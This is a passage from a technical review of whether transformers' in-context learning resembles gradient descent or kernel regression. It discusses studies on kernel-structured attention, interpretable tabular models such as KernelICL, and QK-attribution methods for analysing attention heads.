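According to a rival account, pretrained models learn from a prompt by gradient descent. In its best-known version, Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with fine-tuning the model itself on the examples in the prompt. Attempts to test this account are also relevant to kernel regression, because in both cases researchers infer a mechanism from similarities between internal measurements.

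Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same kind of model, a GPT-like network with 1.3 billion parameters. One measure is the cosine similarity between the change in each attention layer's output when the examples appear in the prompt and the change when the model instead trains on them. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to a standard length before computing the changes. Deutch and colleagues show that this scaling makes unrelated changes look similar. If the original output has length 1 and two unrelated random changes each have length $\sqrt{3}$, the changes are at right angles, but after scaling their cosine similarity is 0.25.

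They then ran the comparison on untrained networks, which cannot learn in context. On this measure, the untrained network scored 0.09 on SST-2, against 0.05 for the trained one, and the two scored about the same on film reviews (0.18 untrained, 0.17 trained). The trained network scored higher on only one of the five tasks. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention weights, the trained network scored much higher on one task (0.31 against 0.05) and about the same on others. Most of the apparent match with gradient descent therefore required no learning. Han and colleagues did not publish the same check with an untrained GPT-J, which would show how much agreement the prompts and the voting rule produce by themselves.

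Deutch and colleagues also point out that each layer in a forward pass depends only on the layers below it, while ordinary gradient descent updates a layer using information from the layers above. They built a variant of gradient descent in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. Averaged over six datasets, this variant raised the similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for the attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the changes in attention weights. They still consider these scores low.

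*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims that the literature often merges. The first, proved by construction, is that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that models pretrained on ordinary text do so on any well-defined task. Experiments that train a transformer directly on regression prompts support only the first claim, because training and testing use the same family of tasks in the same format. The same distinction applies to kernel regression.

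They ask how a model with fixed weights would adjust its step size to the length of the prompt, since one well-known construction uses a step size of $\eta / N$ for $N$ examples. A softmax avoids part of this difficulty by dividing by the total weight. They also observe that at the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros. LLaMA-7B's real matrices are far denser. This difference is weak evidence, because rotating the embedding space turns a sparse matrix into a dense one that computes the same attention scores.

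Shen, Mishra and Khashabi's most general argument against the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent concerns the order of the examples. If an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way, but it has no effect on gradient descent on the average loss. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied with the order, but not in the same way as under gradient descent or two common variants, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In further comparisons, the differences between in-context learning and gradient descent changed with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

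The order argument cannot favour kernel regression over gradient descent, because kernel regression with a fixed kernel does not depend on order either. Both can be made to depend on order, gradient descent by updating the weights after every token, as in the variant Deutch and colleagues built, and kernel regression by using contextual embeddings. The criticism by Deutch and colleagues concerns fine-tuning of the model itself. It does not rule out gradient descent on a much simpler function of the prompt, such as the functional gradient descent of Cheng and colleagues, in which no layer needs information from later layers.

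### Learning curves of newer models

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) later approached the question through behaviour. They gave language models of several sizes sequences of inputs and numerical outputs from functions drawn from Gaussian processes with known kernels, and measured how prediction error fell as examples accumulated. They compared this error with that of Gaussian process regression, which is the lowest achievable, and with that of copying the nearest example's output, which served as an upper reference. The models' learning curves approached the Gaussian process reference and depended strongly on the kernel that generated the functions.

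This experiment gives pretrained models a task with a known best answer, so the comparison is cleaner than in sentiment classification. But smooth functions are easier to predict than rough ones, so the best achievable error depends on the generating kernel, and any competent learner's error curves would vary with it. As with small transformers on Gaussian process tasks, low error is also weak evidence about the method a model uses. The experiment tests whether language models predict about as well as a kernel method, whereas Han and colleagues' claim concerns the weights that one language model gives to its examples.

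*Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (2026) builds on the similarity between in-context learning and kernel regression. It replaces the last layer of models for tabular data with an explicit kernel, so every prediction is a weighted average of training labels.

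## Transformers built to be kernel regressors

A designer can build kernel structure into a transformer's architecture instead of relying on training to produce it. The structure then holds for any weights, including random ones, but is guaranteed only in the part of the network that the designer constrained. Some designs constrain the attention heads, and others only the last step, which turns the network's vectors into a prediction.

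### One matrix for queries and keys

Tsai and colleagues used a single matrix for both queries and keys, as the Reformer does, which makes the exponentiated attention score a strict, symmetric kernel. They compared shared with separate matrices on German-to-English translation (IWSLT'14), scored by BLEU, and on next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), scored by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 24 tokens, one of them correct, would score 24.

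| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Sharing the matrix lowered BLEU by at most 0.3 points, and with the exponential kernel it slightly improved text prediction. Tsai and colleagues trained each model from five random starting points but report only the run with the best validation score, so differences this small could be noise.

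The models in the WikiText-103 runs compared content symmetrically but kept Transformer-XL's asymmetric treatment of position. Tsai and colleagues also built a fully symmetric head, which multiplies a symmetric kernel for content by another for position. The product of two strict kernels is also a strict kernel. This head reached 34.71 BLEU, the best translation score in their comparison, and a perplexity of 24.28 on WikiText-103. Transformer-XL's method reached a perplexity of 24.10, and the original transformer, which adds content and position vectors before comparing them, reached 30.97. Most of the gain in text prediction therefore comes from separating position from content, which Transformer-XL does without symmetry. The fully symmetric head needs two matrices, one fewer than Transformer-XL.

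These results are a little surprising, because a shared matrix rules out the ideal induction head. Suppose a text contains "a red fox ran" and later "the red", and the shared matrix adds the vectors of the current and the preceding token. At the second "red", the query is "red" plus "the". The keys at "fox" ("fox" plus "red") and at the first "red" ("red" plus "a") each match the query on one token, and the key at the current position matches it on both. The head therefore gives "fox" and the first "red" equal weight, and gives the current position more. Later layers could subtract the unwanted contributions. Tsai and colleagues report task scores but not which heads their models formed, so their results don't show how well symmetric models copy from context.

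### Kernels learned from labels, kernels chosen for speed

*A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* removes the query and key matrices altogether. Each head receives a slice of every token's vector and uses it as both query and key. Training adjusts the kernel instead, which has the form

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \phi_k(x)\, \phi_k(x'),$$

where each feature $\phi_k$ is a simple function with its own parameters. A sum of this kind is an inner product, so the kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite whatever the features are. The attention heads use positive features, which keep the weights positive.

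A separate first phase, taking 20 per cent of the training steps, chooses the features. It maximises the average of $y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$ over pairs of training examples with labels of $+1$ or $-1$, which favours kernels that give high values to pairs with the same label. "Coulomb" refers to an added penalty that pushes the features' parameters apart, as like charges repel, to keep the features from all becoming identical. The second phase freezes the kernel and trains the rest of the network.

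Learned kernels gave mixed results in a two-layer transformer tested on three text classification tasks. On SST-2, the best learned kernel reached 81.9 per cent accuracy, against 81.4 for the same features without the learning phase and 80.5 for ordinary softmax attention with separate matrices. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the best learned kernel reached 79.1 per cent and ordinary attention 80.1. The learning phase raised accuracy in 13 of the 21 comparisons with the same features without it, and roughly doubled the training time. The gains may be uneven because the learning phase compares whole sentences, while the heads then use the kernel to compare tokens. A kernel that separates positive reviews from negative ones may not pick out the useful words within a review.

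The sum over features also allows a faster computation. Ordinary attention computes a weight for every pair of positions, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. If $K(q, k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, the head can reorder the sum:

$$\sum_j \bigl(\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_j)\bigr)\, v_j^\top = \phi(q)^\top \Bigl(\sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top\Bigr).$$

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the head computes it once and reuses it for every query. For 10,000 tokens and 256 features, averaging the values takes about 5 million multiplications per value component instead of 100 million. For the 128-token texts in the Coulomb experiments, the reordering takes more multiplications than ordinary attention. Linear attention (Katharopoulos et al., 2020) and the Performer (Choromanski et al., 2021) use kernels to reduce computation in this way.

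A kernel adopted for speed does little to help someone interpret the model. It saves time by never computing the individual attention weights, which that person would want to see. The Performer also keeps separate query and key matrices, so its QK matrix can be as asymmetric as any other. Even when a head has a strict kernel on tokens, as in Tsai and colleagues' models, later layers transform its output before the network makes a prediction.

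### Moving the kernel to the output

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) puts the kernel at the end of the network. Its system, KernelICL, predicts a missing column in a table, such as the diagnosis in a set of patient records. KernelICL starts from the model in *TabICL* (2025), a transformer that receives labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass. TabICL trains on synthetic tables and needs no further training on a new one, so its labelled rows act like the solved examples in a prompt. Its last step is a small feed-forward network, or MLP, that turns a row's vector into class probabilities. KernelICL replaces the MLP with the Nadaraya-Watson formula, applied to the rows' vectors.

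Miftachov and colleagues sort prediction methods into four levels of interpretability, each adding a constraint to the one before.

| Level | Constraint | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0, opaque | None | Nothing without a separate explanation method |
| 1, mechanistic | The prediction is a weighted average of known labels | A weight for every known row |
| 2, geometric | One function computes the vectors of known and new rows | Weights that measure similarity in a single space |
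| 3, distance-based | The weight falls with distance in that space | Nearer rows count for more |

Label averaging is the most demanding of the four claims about ordinary transformers, but the levels require it first because a designer can impose it directly at the output. The levels do not require a strict kernel, and the nearest-neighbour rule at level 3 is not even symmetric. Among the inputs 0, 1 and 3, the nearest neighbour of 3 is 1, but the nearest neighbour of 1 is 0.

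A second scale ranks methods by how much they adapt to each table. At the lowest level, the kernel and the vectors are fixed. Methods at higher levels adapt the bandwidth, then the vectors, and finally the form of the kernel. KernelICL adapts the bandwidth and the vectors but keeps the form of the kernel simple, so nearly all the complexity is in the vectors.

### A shared space for known and new rows

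Level 2 is hard to reach with in-context learning because the transformer treats known and new rows differently. It adds labels to the known rows and uses only those rows as context for the new rows, which have no labels. Two identical patients, one known and one new, would get different vectors, and the distance between those vectors would mean little.

KernelICL therefore passes the known rows through the transformer twice, once with their labels as context and once without labels, as if they were new. It keeps only the vectors from the unlabelled rows, so a known row and an identical new row get identical vectors. Only the third stage of TabICL has to process the known rows again, because the first two, which process columns and then rows, already treat all rows alike. On very large tables the time to compute the vectors doubles, but in the benchmark below the total running time rose by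 only 9 to 16 per cent.

KernelICL then offers three heads for turning vectors into weights. One uses the exponentiated dot product of standard attention, one uses the Gaussian kernel, and one uses a nearest-neighbour rule that weights the closest few rows equally and ignores the rest. The dot-product head reaches level 2 and the other two reach level 3. For each table, Miftachov and colleagues choose the kernel's scale, which sets its bandwidth, or the number of neighbours by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on held-out labelled rows. They fine-tuned TabICL with the dot-product and Gaussian heads on 320,000 synthetic tables. Gradient descent can't train through the sorting in the nearest-neighbour rule, so that head uses the vectors trained for the Gaussian head.

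### Counting the rows that matter

A weighted average of 50,000 labels is transparent in principle but no one could read it. Miftachov and colleagues measure the problem with the perplexity of the weights:

$$\text{PPL}(w) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i\Bigr).$$

This is the same kind of quantity as a language model's perplexity, but over rows instead of tokens. Five equal weights give a perplexity of 5. In the small regression example with inputs 0, 1 and 3, the weights 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08 have a perplexity of 2.4, and narrowing the bandwidth to 0.5 lowers it to 1.4. Dividing by the number of known rows gives the relative perplexity, which can be compared across tables of different sizes.

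Miftachov and colleagues tested KernelICL on 55 datasets. As a control, they fine-tuned TabICL the same way but kept an MLP head. The last column of the table converts each average into a number of rows for a dataset with 1,000 known rows.

| Head | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) | Rows out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 82.91 | none | none |
| Gaussian | 82.87 | 28.63 | 286 |
| Gaussian, no shared space | 82.44 | 40.59 | 406 |
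| Dot product | 82.88 | 28.81 | 288 |
| Dot product, no shared space | 82.79 | 47.35 | 474 |
| Nearest neighbours, number chosen per table | 82.79 | 11.89 | 119 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Five nearest neighbours, no shared space | 78.96 | 0.28 | 5 |

The Gaussian head scored 0.04 percentage points below the MLP. Giving every row equal weight scores about 70 per cent, so the kernel heads keep nearly all of the network's advantage over that baseline. The published TabICL scored 83.05 per cent, or 83.33 when it averaged over 32 differently arranged copies of the input. KernelICL leaves out this averaging because it would make the weights harder to interpret.

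In a table of 1,000 rows, the Gaussian head spreads its weight as widely as an equal average of 286 rows, which is more past patients than a doctor will check before accepting a diagnosis. In the largest dataset, with about 83,000 known rows, the same percentage would be nearly 24,000 rows. Five neighbours make a list that a person can read, but using them is 1.6 points less accurate than the MLP. The figure of 0.28 per cent for five neighbours is an average over tables of very different sizes. In a table of 1,000 rows, five neighbours are 0.5 per cent.

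Perplexity can also mislead about a single prediction. If one row has half the weight and 999 others share the rest equally, the perplexity is 63, although a reader would learn a lot from the heaviest row alone.

The shared space matters most for the short lists. With five neighbours it added 2.3 points of accuracy, compared with 0.4 for the Gaussian head and 0.1 for the dot-product head, which needs no distances. It also narrowed the Gaussian head's weights from 406 rows to 286 and the dot-product head's from 474 to 288. Here too, requiring symmetry did little harm to accuracy, and this time it improved accuracy slightly.

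Miftachov and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between KernelICL and the unconstrained models. That finding is weak, because by the same criterion the Gaussian head does not differ significantly from CatBoost, a decision-tree method that scored 81.47 per cent. The small gap to the MLP is better evidence that the kernel reduces performance only slightly. The datasets are also less varied than their number suggests. Nine of the 55 concern exchange rates, and two bankruptcy datasets have the same numbers of rows and columns. All 55 have two classes, so the results do not cover regression or tasks with more classes.

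### Why the constraint costs so little

An unconstrained TabICL already places rows with the same prediction close together. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared its predictions with a vote among the five nearest rows at each layer, on 49 datasets. A vote based on the raw columns agreed with TabICL 81.7 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 88.5 per cent after the first in-context layer and 93.6 per cent after the twelfth and last. This is partly expected, since an MLP usually gives similar outputs for similar vectors. But it helps explain why the kernel head loses little accuracy, since the head makes exact a relation that already held approximately.

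It also makes the lists of neighbours harder to interpret. If the last layer groups rows by the label the network is about to predict, "similar" cases may simply be cases with the same predicted label. KernelICL's second pass increases this risk because known rows enter as if they were new, while the context still contains a copy of each with its label. A known row's vector can therefore carry its actual label, while a new row's vector can carry only a predicted one. In the extreme case, the vectors would encode only the predicted probability. The kernel head could still be accurate, but its neighbours would be rows with the same predicted probability, even if they had little else in common.

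There is some evidence against that extreme. On the Pima diabetes data, Miftachov and colleagues compared the five neighbours KernelICL chose for each patient with the five closest in the raw columns. For each column, they measured the average distance between a patient and the neighbours, relative to the average over all columns. With KernelICL, this distance fell from 1.21 to 0.59 for glucose and from 1.17 to 0.81 for body mass index, both established risk factors, but rose for insulin and skin thickness. Accuracy on the 154 test patients rose from 68.8 to 75.3 per cent, or ten more patients classified correctly. KernelICL's neighbours therefore share features that matter for diabetes, though this would also follow if they shared a predicted risk that depends mainly on glucose.

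### The influence that the weights miss

In classical kernel regression, reversing the label of a row with weight 0.10 moves the predicted probability by 0.10. In KernelICL the labels also enter the transformer that computes the vectors, so reversing one label can change every vector and therefore every weight, and the prediction might move by more or less than 0.10. When the prediction uses five neighbours, even the label of a row with no weight can affect it by changing which rows are closest. Miftachov and colleagues write that such predictions use exactly the chosen number of samples, but this is true only of the last step.

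A model built to average labels can thus fail a stricter test, which requires that a change in any label change the answer by exactly that amount times the label's weight. To pass, the model would need vectors that do not depend on the labels, and the network would then lose a source of information about which columns matter.

Accuracy does not settle which rows the explanation should list, either. When Miftachov and colleagues shortened the vectors that the kernel compares from 512 components to 16, the dot-product head's accuracy fell only from 82.88 to 82.79 per cent, but its relative perplexity rose from 29 to 60 per cent. Two versions can therefore predict almost equally well while attributing their predictions to very different numbers of rows.

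### SoftKNN-ICL

*In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2025) had already introduced SoftKNN-ICL, a tabular transformer that averages labels. Its 12 layers compute vectors for known and new rows, and a final softmax turns the scores $q^\top W k$ into weights for the average. The head guarantees the smoother form and label averaging, but not a symmetric kernel, because $W$ is freely learned and known rows carry their labels while new ones do not. It is therefore at level 1.

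Koshil and colleagues trained the network on 24.6 million synthetic datasets and tested it on 30 real ones with at most 2,000 rows. They scored it by AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN (unconstrained transformer) | 0.886 |
| TabForestPFN (unconstrained, same synthetic data as SoftKNN-ICL) | 0.882 |
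| SoftKNN-ICL, all rows | 0.880 |
| SoftKNN-ICL, ten highest weights | 0.861 |
| SoftKNN-ICL, five highest weights | 0.846 |
| Five nearest neighbours in the raw columns | 0.827 |

Like KernelICL, SoftKNN-ICL loses almost no performance when every row can contribute, but it loses more when only a few rows can. On two-dimensional test problems, it concentrated its weight on a few points where the nearest labels agreed and spread it over more points where they were noisy. A kernel with one bandwidth for the whole table can't adapt like this. Koshil and colleagues also found that it tended to select points of the same class, which is consistent with the suspicion that the vectors already contain the answer.

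SoftKNN-ICL and KernelICL have not been compared directly. No public code for SoftKNN-ICL was available, so Miftachov and colleagues substituted a version of KernelICL with the dot-product head, no shared space and a fixed scale. The substitute reached 82.69 per cent accuracy with a relative perplexity of 61 per cent, compared with 82.88 and 29 per cent for the full dot-product version. It is built on TabICL and not on Koshil and colleagues' network, so these figures measure the value of KernelICL's additions and do not rank the two systems.

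### Rudin's argument

Both groups appeal to Rudin's 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. People usually explain an opaque model by applying a second method afterwards, such as SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed. These estimates can be unfaithful, meaning they don't accurately describe what the model computed. For decisions with serious consequences, Rudin prefers models that people can follow directly.

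The kernel heads avoid the objection about faithfulness at the last step, because their weights directly produce the prediction and are not estimated by a second method. The accuracy figures also weaken the most common reply to Rudin, that interpretable models predict less well, at least for tables with two classes and for readers who can accept long lists.

The objection also applies to how the network selects data points. A doctor who sees that five past patients determined a prediction will want to know why the network used those five, and that depends on vectors from an unconstrained transformer. Koshil and colleagues acknowledge that it "remains unclear why these points are chosen". The comparison of glucose distances on the diabetes data is itself the kind of after-the-fact explanation Rudin warns about. Additive models, which predict with a sum of one function per column, come closer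 to what she asks for, because a person can follow them from the input to the answer.

The later workshop version, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, reports the same results but claims less. It replaces "interpretable" in the title with "inspectable" and limits the claim to the prediction layer. It also adds a case in which the model was wrong. A 67-year-old without diabetes has a glucose level of 194, and KernelICL predicts diabetes because the three nearest patients, with levels of 190, 197 and 195, all have it. The paper suggests that a doctor would notice how much younger these patients are and might overrule the model. Two of them are 39 and 55, but the nearest is 66. The list of patients does show the doctor that the prediction rests on glucose. Koshil and colleagues have not tested whether such lists improve decisions, and they leave a user study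 to future work.

### Language models

In this line of work, the closest thing to an imposed kernel for text is Tsai and colleagues' symmetric attention, which constrains the attention heads but not the output. Constraining the output instead is harder for a language model than for a model that predicts from a table. In a table, the right answer is always one of the labels in the known rows, but the next word of a text often has not appeared earlier in it. A network whose output was only an average of the tokens in its context could never produce a new word. To do so, it would need a much larger collection of examples, such as its training text, or a second source of predictions alongside the kernel.

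Another reason the tabular results may not carry over to language models is that tabular models are trained directly to predict labels from labelled examples. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which links tabular models to nearest-neighbour methods, distinguishes its findings from in-context learning in language models for this reason.

Researchers who build interpretable language models have mostly imposed constraints other than kernel structure. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) trains small GPT-2-style models, with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, that predict through 623 named concepts. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) cites Rudin's essay and image classifiers that rely on prototypes (learned typical examples). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes closer to kernel regression by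 requiring the model to retrieve training examples it treats as similar to its output. This is a weaker requirement than a kernel head meets, because a kernel head computes its answer from the similar examples.

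## When a kernel description explains a model's behaviour

In the parts of a network that a designer has not constrained, a kernel description is a hypothesis about what training produced. The easiest test is whether the description matches the model's answers, but quite different procedures can give the same answers. A description explains more if it also predicts what happens when the context, the network or the kind of data changes.

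Suppose a researcher has chosen an embedding, a kernel and a bandwidth, and claims that a model averages the labels in its context with the resulting weights. Four tests bear on the claim:

- In the output test, the researcher compares the description's answers with the model's on inputs that played no part in choosing the kernel.
- In the context test, the researcher changes, removes or reorders examples and predicts the new answer beforehand.
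- In the intervention test, the researcher alters the supposed kernel inside the network, for instance by editing a head's keys, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.
- In the transfer test, the researcher repeats the comparison on data of a different kind from the data used to fit the kernel.

Han and colleagues ran an output test when they compared the vote of one GPT-J head with GPT-J's answers. Most of the other evidence from trained models also comes from output tests.

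### The context test by hand

In the small regression problem, the inputs are 0, 1 and 3 and the labels are 0, 1 and 0. For a new input of 1 and a bandwidth of 1, the weights are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and the prediction is 0.57. Once the kernel is fixed, a kernel description also specifies how any edit to the context would affect the prediction.

| Change to the context | New prediction |
|---|---|
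| Label of input 0 becomes 1 | 0.92 |
| Label of input 3 becomes 1 | 0.65 |
| Both of these labels become 1 | 1.00 |
| Label of input 1 becomes 0 | 0 |
| Input 0 disappears | 0.88 |
| Input 3 disappears | 0.62 |
| The examples change places | 0.57 |

Flipping a label moves the answer by that example's weight, and flipping two labels moves it by the sum of their weights. Reordering the examples doesn't change the answer. Removing an example rescales the other weights without changing their ratio. Without input 3, the weights 0.35 and 0.57 become 0.38 and 0.62.

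The kernel description needs a small correction for language models because they apply a softmax after any averaging. If the model's score for each of two labels is $c$ times the total weight on that label, then flipping the label of an example with weight $\alpha$ changes the log-odds by $2c\alpha$. The effects of several flips therefore add up in the log-odds, not in the probabilities.

Real models often fail the strict form of this test. Language models' outputs depend on the order of their examples. KernelICL guarantees a weighted average only at its last step, and flipping a label also changes the vectors that determine the weights. Such failures rule out a fixed kernel, but not a kernel that depends on the context in a way the researcher specified beforehand.

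### Rival accounts

For example, a context might contain three examples at input 1, all labelled +1, and a fourth at input 2.5. If the new input is 2, the fourth example is closest. Four procedures could produce the answer. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the closest label. Kernel regression averages the labels, weighted here by a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. Kernel gradient descent uses the same kernel and runs until it fits every label. Bayesian averaging here starts with two equally likely rules, "the label is +1" and "the label is −1", assumes one label in ten is wrong, and weights each rule by how well it explains the examples.

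| Procedure | Prediction if the fourth label is +1 | Prediction if it is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Kernel regression | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Kernel gradient descent | 1.12 | −0.41 |
| Bayesian averaging | 0.80 | 0.78 |

When all the labels agree, every procedure predicts +1, so a test that records only the predicted class cannot distinguish them. With one contrary label, two procedures predict +1 and two predict −1. In kernel regression, the three repeated examples together outweigh the closer one. Gradient descent has to fit the function at input 1 only once, so the repetitions don't affect its final prediction. The Bayesian average treats the contrary label as a probable mistake.

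Gradient descent has to run for many steps here because a single adaptive step gives the same function as kernel regression. At bandwidths below about 0.58, kernel regression gives the closest example more weight than the other three together and also predicts −1. Choosing the bandwidth after seeing the model's answer would therefore let kernel regression fit either answer, so the bandwidth has to be set using other prompts.

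Randomly chosen prompts may include few on which competing accounts of a model's behaviour make different predictions. If four accounts agree on 90 prompts out of 100, a model that follows any one of them will match the other three at least 90 per cent of the time. Only the remaining ten prompts provide evidence about which account is right, so it makes sense to construct more like them.

### The embedding objection

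Even a kernel description that passes these tests may explain little. The network turns each input into a vector before the kernel compares them. If those vectors already group the inputs by their answers, nearly any kernel would give the right answers, and the model's behaviour is mainly explained by the learned embedding.

The experiments by Miftachov and colleagues support this objection, because the choice of kernel mattered far less than the choice of embedding. Their three kernel heads were almost equally accurate, but nearest neighbours in the learned space were about 5 points more accurate than nearest neighbours in the raw columns, at a similar number of neighbours. On artificial tables with two informative columns and 18 columns of noise, kernels on the raw columns did much worse, while KernelICL still separated the classes cleanly because its vectors had filtered out the noise.

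The statement "the model averages the labels of similar cases" may be true and still leave out most of the explanation. To explain the model's behaviour, a kernel description must also specify what the network compares to determine similarity.

### Splitting an attention score into features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes QK attribution, a method Anthropic developed for this purpose. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often label these directions, called features, by looking at the text on which they are active. For example, one feature might be active on names of aunts and uncles.

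Let $f_i$ be the features, with activations $a_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ at the key position, and let $M$ be the head's QK matrix. Because the score is linear in each of the two vectors, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$x^\top M x' = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \bigl(f_i^\top M f_j\bigr) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

The bias terms come from a constant vector that the autoencoder adds, and the error terms come from whatever it fails to reconstruct. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar expansion and separates out the factor in brackets, which depends only on the weights. That factor gives how strongly two features attract each other in any prompt, while the activations determine which pairs matter in a particular prompt.

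The softmax exponentiates the sum, so each pair multiplies the head's unnormalised weight. A pair that adds 3 to the score multiplies the weight by about 20, and one that adds 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.6. The head's kernel is therefore a product of simpler, labelled comparisons.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two comparisons contributed independently to the attention scores. A feature for "Mary" at the query matched a feature for "the token after Mary" at the key, and a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the query matched the same feature at the key. Pairs that took one feature from each comparison contributed little. The first comparison is the one an induction head makes, while the second is closer to ordinary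 similarity of meaning.

The same decomposition makes the intervention test possible. In a simpler prompt, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text. Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried most of the information between the two places, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. In those heads they weakened the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys, so the values stayed the same. The model then produced generic names of aunts instead of "Sally", so the comparison the decomposition had identified was necessary for the answer.

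Another experiment shows that heads can respond to mismatches. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend more strongly if the colour fits the object, and others if it does not. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance and discordance heads. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one at the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of the QK matrices were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. A similarity kernel could describe the concordance heads, but it predicts the opposite of what the discordance heads do, as it does with the layers that learned to classify by elimination.

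### What QK attribution leaves out

The decomposition covers the score of one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others. A score of 3.5 gives a position 97 per cent of the attention if the only other position scores 0, and 12 per cent if the other position scores 5.5. Kamath and colleagues can compute the decomposition for every position, but they still have to search by hand for the features that kept attention away from the other positions.

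A description based on the features of the incoming vectors can also miss the effect of position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside the head according to their place in the text, so part of the comparison does not appear in those features. Other heads can hide an effect too, because later heads may start attending to a position when earlier ones stop. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this is why they had to change so many heads in the "Sally" experiment. With the attention patterns of the untouched heads frozen, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

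The error terms matter most for the embedding objection. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the attention heads found the right option, B, through a feature that marks correct answers. Kamath and colleagues explained why the heads attended to B once the feature had marked it as correct. The objection concerns the earlier step of computing that feature, which they could not work out in detail because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

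### How much of the score the features cover

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the features that a head compares, without using a dictionary. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks about, then average the products $q k^\top$ over keys that match the query on this property and subtract the average over keys that do not match. The largest components of the difference give the directions in which the head's queries and keys represent the property.

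In a small head trained on a retrieval task with known hidden variables, swapping the coordinates of two keys along the recovered directions moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping the same number of random directions had much less effect. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, some heads pick out the items of a given category from a list. Five directions represented fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and queries and keys of the same category lined up along them. The heads therefore matched queries to similar keys within a small part of their space, even though a separate direction distinguished all queries from all keys. A swap along the five directions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, but not all of it, so the heads also relied on something else.

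In a second task, the model read which object was in which box and had to name the box that held one of them. The heads used two or three directions that encoded the order in which the pairs appeared, and nine or ten that encoded the identity of the object. Changing both groups moved most of the attention. Lee and colleagues also calculated how much each group contributed to a token's score, and in their example a visible part of the score remained unexplained. Kernel descriptions would be more convincing if researchers routinely reported this unexplained part.

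The method finds only properties that a researcher thinks of in advance, and it becomes unreliable when a head represents more features than its space has dimensions. The swaps also measure only where attention goes, so they do not show that the model's answer changes as a result.

### Heads on unfamiliar data

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across ordinary text, and its examples show why the transfer test is hard to pass. Earlier work had identified one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as part of the mechanism that counts the characters in a line, where it attends from one line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attends between the pieces of long words, and from the last three digits of a year to the first. A kernel fitted to line breaks would describe only one of these three behaviours.

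Even the behaviour with years has an unexpected limit. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and QK attributions on individual examples paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. That suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

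Another head appeared to match places with people and with other places. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98 per cent of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The vectors for countries and their own cities are similar when they enter this head, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key projections, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero. Anyone who assumed that attention falls with distance between the incoming vectors would therefore have predicted the opposite.

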